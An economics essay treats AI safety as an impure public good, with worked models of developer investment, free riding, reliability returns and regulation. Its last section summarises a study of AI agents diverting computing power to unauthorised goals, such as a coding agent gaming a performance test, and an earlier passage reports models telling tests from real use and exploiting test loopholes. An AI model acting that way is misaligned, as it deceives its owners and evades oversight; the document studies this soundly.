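# AI safety as an impure public good: private returns, capability spillovers and racing

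## What makes a good public, and which parts of AI safety qualify

AI safety is work that lowers the chance of artificial intelligence systems causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Companies and governments pay for this work, but much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing. Economists call a benefit that everyone can share and nobody can be excluded from a public good, and their standard theory predicts that people acting separately will supply too little of it. AI safety fits that theory only in part, because those who do the work also gain from it. Reliable products sell, and careful companies face fewer lawsuits. A good that benefits both its supplier and others is an impure public good.

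Suppose a developer trains its language model to stop inventing facts and to refuse to help with weapons. Developers do make changes like these together. Anthropic, for example, reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 model invented facts markedly less than its predecessor and refused malicious requests much more reliably in computer-security tests. In those tests, it also refused more harmless requests.

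Most of the gain from the first change goes to customers. A lawyer who no longer has to hunt for made-up court cases saves hours and will pay for that, so the developer gets some of the value back in sales. The lawyer's clients and the court also gain a little without paying the developer.

The refusals, by contrast, benefit the possible victims of a weapon that nobody builds. Most of them have never dealt with the developer and will never know they benefited. Customers, meanwhile, may be worse off. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it used automated filters to pass almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because it feared that someone might use Fable 5 to develop a biological weapon. People asking about their lab results got the weaker model too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained filter that cut these hand-offs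 by about 85%, though requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Although the original, crude filter frustrated biologists, it let Anthropic start selling the model sooner. By the company's own account, waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

### Rivalry, excludability and free riding

Economists sort goods into four kinds, according to whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep people from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits the first criterion to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and the second to Richard Musgrave in 1959. A grain of rice is rival because Sally cannot eat it once Bob has. A streetlight is non-excludable because Bob, who pays for one outside his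 house, cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home in its light.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: food, clothes, a house | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema, a streaming service |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: fish in the open ocean | Public good: national defence, street lighting |

Whether a good is public in this sense does not depend on who owns or runs it. The four categories also blend into one another. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, treats both rivalry and excludability as matters of degree. For example, a road that is non-rival at midnight becomes rival at rush hour. Law and technology can also move a good from one category to another. Anyone with a receiver could pick up a radio broadcast until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid.

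An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it, such as factory smoke or the pollination an orchard owner gets from a neighbour's bees. Every public good creates externalities because it benefits outsiders, but many externalities don't involve a public good.

It is hard to get people to pay for public goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a two-person case, which could equally describe two AI developers deciding whether to fund a shared test for dangerous behaviour. The test costs 150 and is worth 100 to each developer, so together they value it at 200 and ought to have it. If they split the bill, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, that developer loses 50 and the other gains 100 without paying. If neither pays, both stay at zero.

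Each developer does better by holding back, whatever the other does. If the other pays, holding back yields 100 and contributing yields 25. If the other does not pay, holding back yields zero and contributing yields a loss of 50. So neither pays and the test never gets made, although both would prefer to share the cost. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Free riding means benefiting while contributing nothing. Economists also speak of easy riding, which means contributing something, but less than would be best for the group, because others' contributions benefit you too.

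People contribute more to public goods in experiments than the theory predicts. In a typical experiment, ten students get €10 each and may put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everybody puts in everything, each student leaves with €20. A lone holdout leaves with €28, so the equilibrium contribution is zero. Actual contributions usually come to between 40% and 60% of the total that would be best for the group, and they fall as the group repeats the game. Companies with shareholders differ from students in a laboratory, so the comparison is limited. Still, the experiments suggest that easy riding, which means contributing something but too little, is a more realistic worry than a complete absence of contributions.

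### Three meanings of "AI safety"

People use "AI safety" to mean a condition of the world, a body of knowledge, or a property of a product, and these differ greatly in how public they are.

A world with a low risk of AI catastrophe is close to a pure public good. One person's security takes nothing from anyone else's, and no one can withhold it from people who did not pay. Nobody can opt out either, so someone who would accept more risk for faster medical progress has to live with the same level of risk as everyone else. On its blog, the research group AI Impacts (2016) called safe and beneficial superintelligence a global public good and borrowed a distinction from the economist Scott Barrett. Some public goods need only one good effort, such as a single country deflecting an asteroid, while others depend on the weakest effort, as when one badly guarded store of nuclear material endangers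 everyone. Keeping AI risk low depends in large part on the weakest effort, so one developer's refusal to help with weapons achieves little if the person asking can get the same help from an equally capable model elsewhere.

Knowledge of how to make systems safe is also non-rival, but its owner can keep it secret, at least for a while. The idea of a steam engine is a public good once it is widely known, although each engine is still private property. Similarly, a published method for detecting deception in a model is open to every developer, but the researchers' time and the computer chips used to find it were private goods that someone had to buy. Using the method also takes chips and expertise, so even after publication some developers can use it more easily than others.

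Whoever produces such knowledge usually keeps only part of its value. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. Regulators, business customers and the public all rely on a good benchmark, but its maker bears the cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about exploratory safety research, which needs money up front and tends to benefit other firms. Neither work measures the shortfall. Both infer it from the kind of good involved, and that inference is reasonable for early-stage research but weaker for a technique that a company can soon use in its own product.

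The safety of one product is the least public of the three, because customers have to pay to get it. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens. It reserved Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for selected partners. One customer's benefit from a reliable model does not reduce another's, apart from the computing power each answer uses, so reliability looks much like a club good.

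Part of a product's safety also benefits people outside the club, though. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall that covered more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. Working brakes protect pedestrians as well as the driver who paid for them. A model's refusal to help with weapons is also a feature of a product that people pay for, but nearly all of its benefit goes to people other than the buyer, through its contribution to a low-risk world.

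### The case for a global public good

By the mid-2020s, the public-goods label had spread from blogs to diplomacy. In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice declared that the global nature of AI risks made it necessary to recognise AI safety as a global public good, meaning one whose benefits reach people everywhere. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), published the following March, is the fullest examination of the idea. Its sixteen authors work at universities and policy institutes in several countries, including China, Britain and the United States.

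They start from classic public goods such as a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war, which benefit everyone and which no country can keep for itself. They argue that protection against AI accidents and misuse is similar, because both the systems and their dangers cross borders. Safety techniques also tend to spread. A company may use intellectual property to hold back an advance for a time, but the field habitually publishes its work, so the advance ends up influencing what others do.

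Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little safety, because a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but "cannot fully capture" the benefits. Each company, and each state, can also count on benefiting from what others spend. They conclude that the public-good framing gives governments an economic reason to fund safety and to coordinate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly observes that a company gains when its competitors improve their security but would still rather not pay to improve its own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count harm to third parties among the reasons that firms have too little incentive to invest.

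Blomquist and colleagues separate the core good, a world with safe AI, from the tools for producing it, some of which are rival or excludable. They point out that some safety work also makes systems more capable, which gives states a motive to keep it to themselves. They also worry that calling AI safety a public good could make it seem like everybody's responsibility, allowing the few leading developers to avoid theirs, and that a company that expects to have to share its safety advances may fund fewer of them.

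That last worry only makes sense if companies were getting something out of safety research in the first place.

### What the supplier keeps

The weak point in the market argument is the word "fully". A company that captures nine-tenths of the value of a safety measure and one that captures one-fiftieth both fail to capture it fully, but the first may well spend close to the right amount, while the second will spend next to nothing unless someone makes it. Classing both cases as an "undersupplied public good" correctly implies that the companies spend too little, but it doesn't indicate by how much, which matters a great deal for policy.

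A company that makes its products safer keeps some of the benefit. Askell and colleagues list the usual returns: customers who will pay more for a safer product, a reputation worth protecting, and the avoidance of lawsuits and burdensome regulation. When markets work well and everyone knows how dangerous each product is, these returns lead companies to invest the socially best amount in product safety. Askell and colleagues stress that AI doesn't meet these conditions, because buyers can rarely judge how risky a complex model is. Even so, the returns are well above zero. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds, in a theoretical model that leaves out catastrophic risks, that an AI model's provider recovers part of the value of its safety work through the fees it charges other businesses.

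A private benefit can change the outcome for the two developers and their shared test. Suppose whoever helps to pay also gets such a benefit, say because customers trust a company that funds safety testing. If it is worth less than 50, neither developer pays, as before. Between 50 and 75, each developer will pay for the whole test if the other won't, but will free ride if the other does, so only one of them pays. Above 75, each prefers to contribute whatever the other does. The public benefit of the test is the same in all three cases, so only the private benefit determines whether the test exists and who pays for it.

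This is the idea of an impure public good, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Cornes and Sandler (1984). The encyclopedia illustrates it with British lighthouses. Nobody could make a passing ship pay for the light, but every ship needed a harbour, and harbours could turn ships away, so shipowners often paid for the lighthouses through port dues. Such arrangements can be unstable. A shopping centre that offers free parking has to recover the cost through the prices in its shops, so a rival can open next door without a car park, charge less, and let its customers park at the first centre. Similarly, a developer that skips the biology filter saves the expense, refuses fewer of biologists' requests, and still benefits from whatever protection its competitors' caution provides.

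A company can release a model that both invents fewer facts and refuses more firmly. Reducing invented facts comes close to paying for itself, but firmer refusals bring the company much smaller private returns. How much safety, and which kinds, would companies provide out of self-interest?

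## The joint-products model of private supply

How much safety a company provides depends on how much of the benefit it keeps and on how it responds to what other companies do. *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984) covers both in a model of joint products, which are two or more outputs of the same activity. In this case, one output is private and one is public.

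*Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption* (Kotchen, 2003) gives the example of shade-grown coffee. Farmers grow it under the canopy of a tropical forest instead of clearing the land, so the forest still shelters migratory birds. Buyers get coffee to drink and also help preserve the forest, which benefits other people too. They pay for some of the birds' habitat even if they don't care about birds. Similarly, when an AI developer tests its product more thoroughly, the same work may both please its customers and make the world slightly safer.

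### What one purchase buys

In Cornes and Sandler's model, a buyer's satisfaction, or utility, depends on three things:

u(c, x, Z)

Here c is ordinary private consumption, x is the private benefit of the joint good (the coffee), and Z is the total public benefit (the forest), including other buyers' contributions. Each unit of the joint good costs p. Buying q units gives the buyer βq of the private benefit and adds γq to the public benefit. The numbers β and γ are properties of the good that the buyer cannot change.

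The buyer has a fixed income, takes other people's purchases as given, and keeps buying until

p = β·MRS(x,c) + γ·MRS(Z,c)

The marginal rate of substitution MRS(x,c) is how much ordinary consumption the buyer would give up for one more unit of the private benefit, and MRS(Z,c) is the same for the public benefit. So the buyer stops buying when the price of another unit equals its total value to the buyer, without counting its value to other people.

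Suppose an extra round of testing costs a developer 10 and yields two units of reliability and one unit of wider safety. If the developer would pay 4 for each extra unit of reliability and 2 for the extra unit of wider safety, the round is worth 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10 to the developer, which just covers the cost. If four other companies also value the wider safety at 2 each, the round is worth 18 to all five. The developer ignores the other 8, so it would cancel the round if the cost rose to 11.

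Setting β to zero removes the private benefit and leaves p = γ·MRS(Z,c), the condition for a pure public good. The developer in the example would then be paying 10 for something worth 2 to it. Exploratory safety research, which tends to benefit other firms, is close to this case.

The private benefit also makes the distribution of income among contributors matter. With a pure public good, moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total supply unchanged, a result that Cornes and Sandler take from the economist Peter Warr. The contributor who loses a dollar gives a dollar less, the one who gains it gives a dollar more, and everyone's own consumption stays the same. This result no longer holds when contributors also benefit privately from their own contributions, as *The Purity of Impure Public Goods* (2021) confirms with a different mathematical method. If AI safety is an impure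 public good, then shifting revenue from one developer to another can change the total amount of safety, even if both were already paying for some.

### How one supplier responds to another

A reaction curve shows how much one party supplies for each amount that the others supply. With a pure public good and no income effects, the curve has a slope of -1, so the supplier cuts one unit for each unit that others add and the total stays the same. A private benefit gives the supplier a reason to cut back less, because a developer that tests less also gets a less reliable product.

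The curve can even slope upward, so that a supplier does more when others do more. This can happen when the private and public benefits are complements, meaning that more of the public benefit raises what the supplier would pay for the private one. For example, a reliable medical chatbot is worth more to its developer if hospitals are still willing to use AI. A disaster caused by a competitor could end that willingness, so the competitor's caution makes the developer's reliability more valuable.

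When others supply more safety, a further unit of wider safety usually becomes less valuable, which gives a developer a reason to supply less. If the benefits are complements, reliability becomes more valuable, which gives the developer a reason to supply more. The curve slopes upward if the rise in the value of reliability, multiplied by β, is larger than the fall in the value of wider safety, multiplied by γ. In the testing example, suppose that other companies' efforts lower the value of wider safety from 2 to 1.5 and raise the value of reliability from 4 to 4.5. The value of a round of testing rises from 10 to 2 × 4.5 + 1.5 = 10.5, and the developer buys more. If the value of reliability had stayed at 4, the round would have been worth 9.5 and the developer would have bought less.

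An income effect can also produce an upward slope. Other people's contributions leave a supplier better off, and it may spend some of that gain on the joint good. In the pure public good model, the slope can be upward only through this effect. Cornes and Sandler (1994), in *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model*, show that it can be upward without the effect in the impure model. Complementarity is therefore the more useful idea for companies, which don't have a fixed income to spend as a household does. Economists have tested the prediction on the military spending of NATO allies.

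The equilibrium lies where the reaction curves cross. If both curves slope down steeply enough, one of two identical suppliers may provide most of the public good while the other contributes little. Which one provides more depends on what each expected from the other at the start. An AI developer that spends far more on safety than a similar competitor may therefore have the same motives but have started with different expectations about what the other would do.

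Cornes and Sandler measure easy riding by dividing the amount supplied in equilibrium by the amount that would be best for the group. This supply ratio is 1 when there is no easy riding and close to zero when there is a lot. They count only the suppliers as the group. For AI, it matters greatly whether the group is the developers or everyone their products might harm.

### Four developers

A simple example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Four developers each choose an amount of safety q, and each receives

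a·q + g·Q − q²/2

The first term is the private return: the developer earns *a* for each unit it supplies. The second is its share of the public benefit. *Q* is the total that all four developers supply, and each developer gains *g* from every unit, whoever supplies it. The last term is the cost, which rises at an increasing rate because developers do the cheap and easy safety work first. Here *g* is 1.

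A developer acting alone gains a + g from supplying another unit. That unit costs it roughly q, the number of units it already supplies, so it stops at q = a + g. If the four developers agreed to maximise their combined payoff, they would count the benefit g to all four, and each would supply a + 4g. The ratio of independent to cooperative supply is therefore (a + g)/(a + 4g), or (a + 1)/(a + 4) when g = 1.

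Safety also benefits people outside the four companies. If each unit is worth G = 20 to them, the best amount for everyone is a + 4g + G per developer, or a + 24.

| Private return (a) | Each supplies alone | Best for the developers | Supply ratio, developers | Best for everyone | Supply ratio, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 25% | 24 | 4% |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 62.5% | 28 | 18% |
| 26 | 27 | 30 | 90% | 50 | 54% |

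With no private return, the developers supply a quarter of what would be best for them as a group. A private return of 4 raises supply to 5 units each, which is 62.5% of the best amount for the group but only 18% of the best amount when outsiders are counted. A perfect agreement among the developers would raise supply only to 8 units each, or 29% of that larger amount, because they would still have no reason to consider outsiders. Making them pay for harm to outsiders would address the larger part of the shortfall.

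A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a smaller welfare loss. In every row, each developer supplies 3 units less than would be best for the developers jointly, because it ignores the benefit of 1 to each of the other three. The resulting loss, compared with full agreement, is also the same in every row, at 4.5 per developer. A private return raises the supplied and ideal amounts equally, so the same gap becomes a smaller fraction of a larger total. This example illustrates Cornes and Sandler's warning that their index does not measure welfare.

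### Do larger groups ride more?

The standard view, dating from Mancur Olson's work in the 1960s, is that easy riding gets worse as a group grows, and it does in the example. With a private return of 4, and ignoring outsiders, the ratio falls from 83% with two developers to 62.5% with four and 36% with ten. Without a private return, it falls from 50% to 25% to 10%.

Cornes and Sandler show that this needn't happen. If reaction curves slope upward, existing suppliers respond to each newcomer's contribution by supplying more. In one case they draw, the amount each party supplies rises as the group grows from two to four, while the best amount per party falls, so the ratio of actual to best supply improves. Their other case involves satiation, a point beyond which more of the public good is worth nothing.

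To add satiation to the example, suppose that safety benefits all the developers as before until the total reaches 20 units, after which only the private return of 4 remains. Two developers still supply 5 each when 6 would be best, a ratio of 83%. Three supply 5 each when 6.7 would be best, a ratio of 75%. But four developers supplying 5 each reach exactly 20, so none of them would gain from an agreement to do more, and the ratio is 100%. Without any private return, it would take twenty developers to reach 100%.

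This is a weak reason to welcome more AI developers. Satiation requires a world so safe that further safety has no value, which is hard to reconcile with the present state of AI. The model also treats a newcomer only as an extra contributor. A new AI company adds a new source of danger as well as a safety team, so the group's need for safety may grow as fast as its supply.

### When one developer's safety changes another's return

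So far in the four-developer example, each developer has supplied the same amount whatever the others did. Adding a term k·q·(others' supply) to each developer's payoff lets them respond to one another. The number k measures how much other developers' safety raises or lowers the return on one's own. If there are two developers, with a = 4 and g = 1, each supplies 5 plus k times what the other supplies.

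| Interaction (k) | Each supplies alone |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 |

At k = 0.5, a developer that sees the other supplying 5 raises its own supply to 7.5. The other responds with 8.75, and both amounts keep rising in smaller and smaller steps toward 10.

A positive k could stand for several things among AI developers, including the business they lose by delaying a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. If the competitors also test for longer, the developer loses fewer customers, so each company's caution makes it easier for the others to be cautious. Governments may face the same calculation, since they are more likely to see safety rules as a sacrifice when other countries have none.

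Reputation could also make k positive. *Competitive Private Supply of Public Goods*, a theoretical paper, finds that people who give to relieve guilt tend to free ride, while those who compete for status give more when others do. When people compete for status, total contributions also rise as their incomes become more equal. If AI companies care about ranking well on safety, a few companies of similar size might likewise respond to one another's safety efforts by increasing their own. There is little evidence that they do. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but government pressure on all of them could have produced the same pattern, and it is unclear how well the measures work over the long term.

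A negative k fits a market in which safety is a selling point. A bank that wants a dependable model will pay extra for the only one available, but once every developer offers one, dependability no longer wins the contract. At k = −0.5, each developer supplies 3.3 units, which is less than it would if the two didn't affect each other. This is still slightly more than the 3 units each that would maximise their combined profits, because each gains partly by taking the other's customers. Similarly, in Tsoy's more detailed model of the AI industry, competition generally leads businesses that build products on top of a language model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Outsiders benefit from the extra safety, and if each unit were still worth 20 to them, the best amount would be 13 units each.

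A positive k can increase both safety and easy riding. At k = 0.25 each developer supplies 6.7 units, up from 5 at k = 0, but the joint best rises from 6 to 12, so the supply ratio drops from 83% to 56%. Each developer's safety now benefits the other more than before, and neither takes that into account.

The equilibrium also breaks down if suppliers encourage one another too strongly. Cornes and Sandler show that, in a group of n identical suppliers, each one's response to a unit from any other must be less than 1/(n − 1). The limit is 1 for two developers, so k = 0.5 is low enough, but for four it is one-third. Four developers with k = 0.5 who began at 5 units each would go to 12.5, then to 23.75, and on without end. In practice budgets and staff would run out, so a k that large is a sign that the example is no longer realistic.

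### When reliability is for sale on its own

Coffee drinkers who don't care about forests can buy ordinary coffee. Cornes and Sandler's model has no such alternative, because the joint good is the only source of the private benefit. In *Impure Public Goods and Technological Interdependencies*, a study of German climate policy, Löschel and Rübbelke (2005) point out that the private effects of a public good can usually be produced independently, and that economists often ignore this.

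Kotchen's model adds two alternatives to the joint good: a conventional product that gives only the private benefit, and a direct donation that gives only the public one. Buyers choose the conventional product only if it provides the private benefit more cheaply per unit than the joint good does. When they can buy both products, the real price of the public benefit is the extra cost of the joint good.

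In the testing example, a round of testing costs 10 and yields two units of reliability and one of wider safety. Suppose the developer can also buy reliability alone at 4 a unit. Two units would cost 8, so the wider safety effectively costs the remaining 2, and a developer that values it at 2 is just willing to pay for testing. If the price of reliability alone falls to 2.50, two units cost 5, and the effective cost of wider safety rises to 5. The developer then switches to buying reliability alone, even though testing still costs 10 and yields the same benefits.

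The effect is weaker if reliability and wider safety are complements, because cheaper reliability then also increases the developer's demand for wider safety. Kotchen finds that wider safety could rise or fall on net in this case. If the two are substitutes, cheaper reliability always reduces the wider safety the developer chooses.

For AI, this means a developer's income from reliability supports wider safety only to the extent that the two are hard to separate. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may both please customers and prevent some dangerous behaviour. Training a model to invent fewer facts does much less to stop it from helping with a weapon. In the four-developer example, suppose a cheap reliability fix gives customers all the reliability they will pay for. Safety work that also improves reliability then earns nothing extra, and *a* falls from 4 to 0.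 Supply falls from 62.5% to 25% of the amount that is best for the developers, and from 18% to 4% of the amount that is best for everyone, even though the companies' products could be as reliable as before.

The alternatives also affect what governments can achieve by paying for safety themselves. Kotchen finds that buyers who purchase both the joint good and the conventional one cut their own contributions by exactly as much as the government adds, so the total doesn't change. This result holds only if income doesn't affect demand for the public benefit and buyers were already contributing voluntarily. A developer that spends nothing on a particular kind of safety has nothing to cut, so government money is most likely to add to the total where private returns are lowest.

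An AI company can also fund outside safety researchers directly, much as a coffee drinker can give to a rainforest charity. If a new technique makes it cheaper to improve reliability and wider safety together, the company does more of this joint work and may reduce its grants. Kotchen shows that if the private and public benefits are substitutes, the cut in donations reduces the public benefit by more than the extra joint work adds. Whether AI companies think this way is an open question, but growth in safety work that also improves products is poor evidence that total safety is growing.

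### Where AI developers differ from coffee drinkers

The buyers in these models are consumers, who may value a forest for its own sake. A company that maximises profit values a safe world only as far as it affects profit, for example because a disaster would bring a ban on its products. That suggests a small g, although some founders and employees do care about safety for other reasons. Cornes and Sandler also assume that each party takes the others' supply as given, which they admit is hard to defend with only two parties and easier to accept in a large group. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, and each watches the others closely and has reason to think about how they will respond.

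Some newer models start with companies rather than buyers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer that invests first and specialist companies that then adapt its technology. Each company chooses both performance and safety above a legal minimum. Because the developer moves first, it can take into account how the specialists will respond, whereas the buyers in Cornes and Sandler's model choose simultaneously and cannot do this.

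The fixed proportions are another problem. A bag of shade-grown coffee comes with a set amount of forest, but a developer decides what its safety team works on. In a chapter called *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the economist James Buchanan argued that such proportions can normally vary within wide limits. For example, a town can build its fire station nearer to one resident or another, and it can train its police to break up riots or to catch safecrackers. Suppose an hour spent reducing invented facts earns a developer 4 and is worth 1 to outsiders, while an hour spent training the AI to refuse weapons requests earns it 1 and is worth 20 to outsiders. A developer that cares only about its own return will spend the hour on invented facts. A joint-products model that fixed the mix at the average of the two would greatly overstate how much self-interest benefits outsiders.

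Chan and Kotchen (2012), in *A Generalized Impure Public Good and Linear Characteristics Model of Green Consumption*, relax this assumption by letting buyers choose among several joint goods with different mixes. They find that the effect of an improvement depends on which good improves. If someone buys two joint goods and the one that better provides the private benefit improves, the total public benefit can fall, and it always does if the two benefits are substitutes. They also correct an error in Kotchen's earlier results, showing that an improvement in a joint good can reduce demand for it. For instance, if organic food becomes more nutritious, a shopper can buy less of it and donate the savings.

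Finally, the models add up everyone's contributions and assume that the benefit grows smoothly with the total, but preventing a catastrophe may require the total to reach a threshold. Suppose that the four developers, each with a private return of 4, face a disaster unless their combined safety reaches 30 units. Acting alone, they supply 20, so the disaster happens despite a supply ratio of 62.5%. One developer could close the gap by itself only by going from 5 units to 15, at a net cost of 50. If the threshold were 21, one developer could close the gap at a net cost of 0.5, and would probably do so if it knew where the threshold was.

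## What developers earn from reliability and customer trust

The example of the four developers assumed a private return on safety. In practice, much of that return has to come from customers. Suppose a company runs its customer service on a chatbot that mishandles 10 conversations in every 1,000, and each failure costs $50 in refunds and lost business. For every 1,000 conversations, a model that mishandled only 4 would save the company $300, so it would pay up to $300 more for that model. A developer would recover its costs if it could make the improvement for less than that.

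Askell and colleagues take this argument from the economics of product safety. Reputation strengthens it, because a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has good reason to treat their losses as its own. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that some research has found a more complicated link between safety failures and reputation.

### Why customers may not pay for safer AI

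The company with the chatbot will pay the extra $300 only if it can tell which model fails less often, and buyers rarely can. A buyer who can't tell two models apart will pay the same for both, so the developer that spent more on safety gets nothing back. Outside assessors could supply some of the missing information. Buyers can also count failures after release, but this works only for common faults. A business will soon notice a fault that affects one conversation in a hundred, but it may never encounter one that affects one in ten million.

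Developers don't fully know how safe their models are, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety without meaning to. The problem has grown since Askell and colleagues' 2019 paper. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers may miss a dangerous capability before release.

Even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay for the safety of others. When a court system buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend, the software's mistakes mostly hurt the defendants. Other harms, such as declining trust in what people read online, are spread so widely that nobody can trace them to one company. A developer does consider disasters big enough to hurt its own customers, though it may give them too little weight.

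Customer pressure also takes time to work. Askell and colleagues consider a case in which one company suddenly builds a system years ahead of all others. That company might gain more by using the system to undermine its competitors than by pleasing customers, whose opinions would no longer restrain it much.

Drug companies also profit from being first, but they don't generally race to release untested medicines. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure together make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

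### One provider and many businesses

Tsoy works out how much safety the market channel produces when it does function. The analysis considers one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, which build products on it. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Bad advice harms the reputation of the agency or gets it fined, while the provider bears neither loss.

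The provider moves first by paying for safety training data, which improves the model for everyone. It then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add safety data of their own, and finally they compete for customers. More data means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns. A business's cost per unit of output is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Tsoy's symbols have different meanings from those in the joint-products model. Here *a* is the cost that remains with perfect safety training, and *b* measures how much accidents add to that cost. The business buys *k* units of safety data and the provider buys *n*. The provider's data is less relevant to any one business, so Tsoy raises *n* to a power ρ between 0 and 1. The number β measures how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates.

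A business buys data until the next unit costs as much as it saves. If each unit costs λ, and *A* is the profit lost when cost per unit of output rises by one, the business buys

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The total amount of safety data the business wants is k_m, and the business buys whatever the provider has not already supplied. With hypothetical values of β = 1, λ = 1 and bA = 400, k_m is the square root of 400, or 20.

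| Units of safety data | Profit lost to accidents | Cost of data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Under the formula, a business wants less data when its buyers are poorly informed. If accidents cost the business money only through customers' reactions, and customers notice just a quarter of them, *b* falls to a quarter of its former value and the business wants 10 units of data instead of 20. Harm to people who are not customers affects *b* only if it leads to a fine or a lawsuit.

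Competition gives each business a further reason to invest, since lower accident costs help it take customers from its rivals. Suppose four businesses sell products that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). A cost reduction is then worth twice as much to the business that makes it as to the four together. Each wants 20 units of safety data, although about 14 would maximise their combined profits.

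That is too much safety only from the industry's point of view. Consumers also gain when lower costs lead to more output and lower prices, and counting this raises the best amount of safety in the example to about 21 units. With four businesses, competition pushes safety above that amount only if their products are closer substitutes, above about 0.67 on the scale. Adding competitors does not necessarily make products safer. With two businesses instead of four, each would sell more, lose more from accidents, and want about 23 units.

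The provider has the opposite problem. Its data helps every business, but the provider has already paid for the data when it negotiates fees, so it recovers only part of what the data is worth. Suppose the provider's data costs 0.25 a unit and ρ is 0.5, so that 64 units from the provider are worth 8 of a business's own. A provider that kept the full gain would buy 64 units. If it keeps only half, through a flat subscription fee, it buys 16 units, which are worth 4 of a business's own.

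The provider's underinvestment doesn't make the products less safe in this example, because each business still wants 20 units in total and buys 16 of its own instead of 12. The total bill for data rises from about 64 to 68, because the four businesses pay separately for improvements that the provider could have made once for all of them. Underinvestment can reduce safety when the provider's data is so plentiful that the businesses buy none, although competition among them pushes safety up. Fees per token are slightly worse than subscriptions because they discourage use of the model, which leaves the provider with a smaller share of the gain. In the example, the provider then buys about 12 units instead of 16.

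A government could apply minimum safety rules either to the finished products or to the provider's model. In the example, a rule requiring 15 units of safety data in each product would change nothing, since the businesses already have 20. A requirement of 30 would make the products safer and cost each business about 3 in profit. If the rule instead required the provider to buy 64 units, the businesses would cut their own purchases from 16 to 12. The industry would save money, but no product would become safer. The government would have to require more than 400 units from the provider to make the products safer.

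Neither kind of rule reduces total safety in Tsoy's model, as long as everyone stays in the market. Very strict rules could lead businesses to stop using AI or make the provider withdraw. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, however, concludes that a weak rule can lower safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to that paper's model, which treats costs more simply and leaves out direct competition and bargaining. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is optimistic because an AI model's safety is hard to measure.

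Shifting some of the businesses' existing liability to the provider would change only the fees, because the provider would pass the cost on. Competition among providers would lower fees but also leave investment unchanged, as long as switching was costly. If switching were free, providers would undercut one another until none made a profit.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only frequent, relatively small errors, such as bad advice or offensive language, that become steadily rarer with more training data. Its finding that competition encourages safety investment is therefore weak evidence of whether developers will prevent a rare disaster whose victims are mostly strangers to them.

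### When AI agents serve their own goals

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) whether market prices can limit how far AI agents pursue goals of their own. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In the market Pinter studies, companies give agents computing power, and the agents may divert some of it. For example, a coding agent might work on passing a performance test without producing the software its owner wanted.

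Each agent in the model divides its computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task. It pursues both the company's profit and a score on the unauthorised task, which is worth nothing to the owner. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses its computing power. Each additional unit of computing power the agent diverts to the unauthorised task raises the score by less than the one before.

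Falling wages limit how much computing power agents divert. If agents throughout the economy divert more, employees have less computing power to work with, so companies want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the next unit of useful computing more profitable. Total profits are lower, but an agent gives up more profit by diverting another unit, which discourages it from doing so.

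Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the chance of a common loss, an event that destroys part of the economy's output. This could begin when an agent attacks another company's systems or when a failure spreads through shared software. A common loss would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so the more likely it becomes, the less an agent gains from useful work. Each agent's diversion therefore encourages the others to divert more. This feedback would disappear if a common loss reduced the score in the same proportion as profits.

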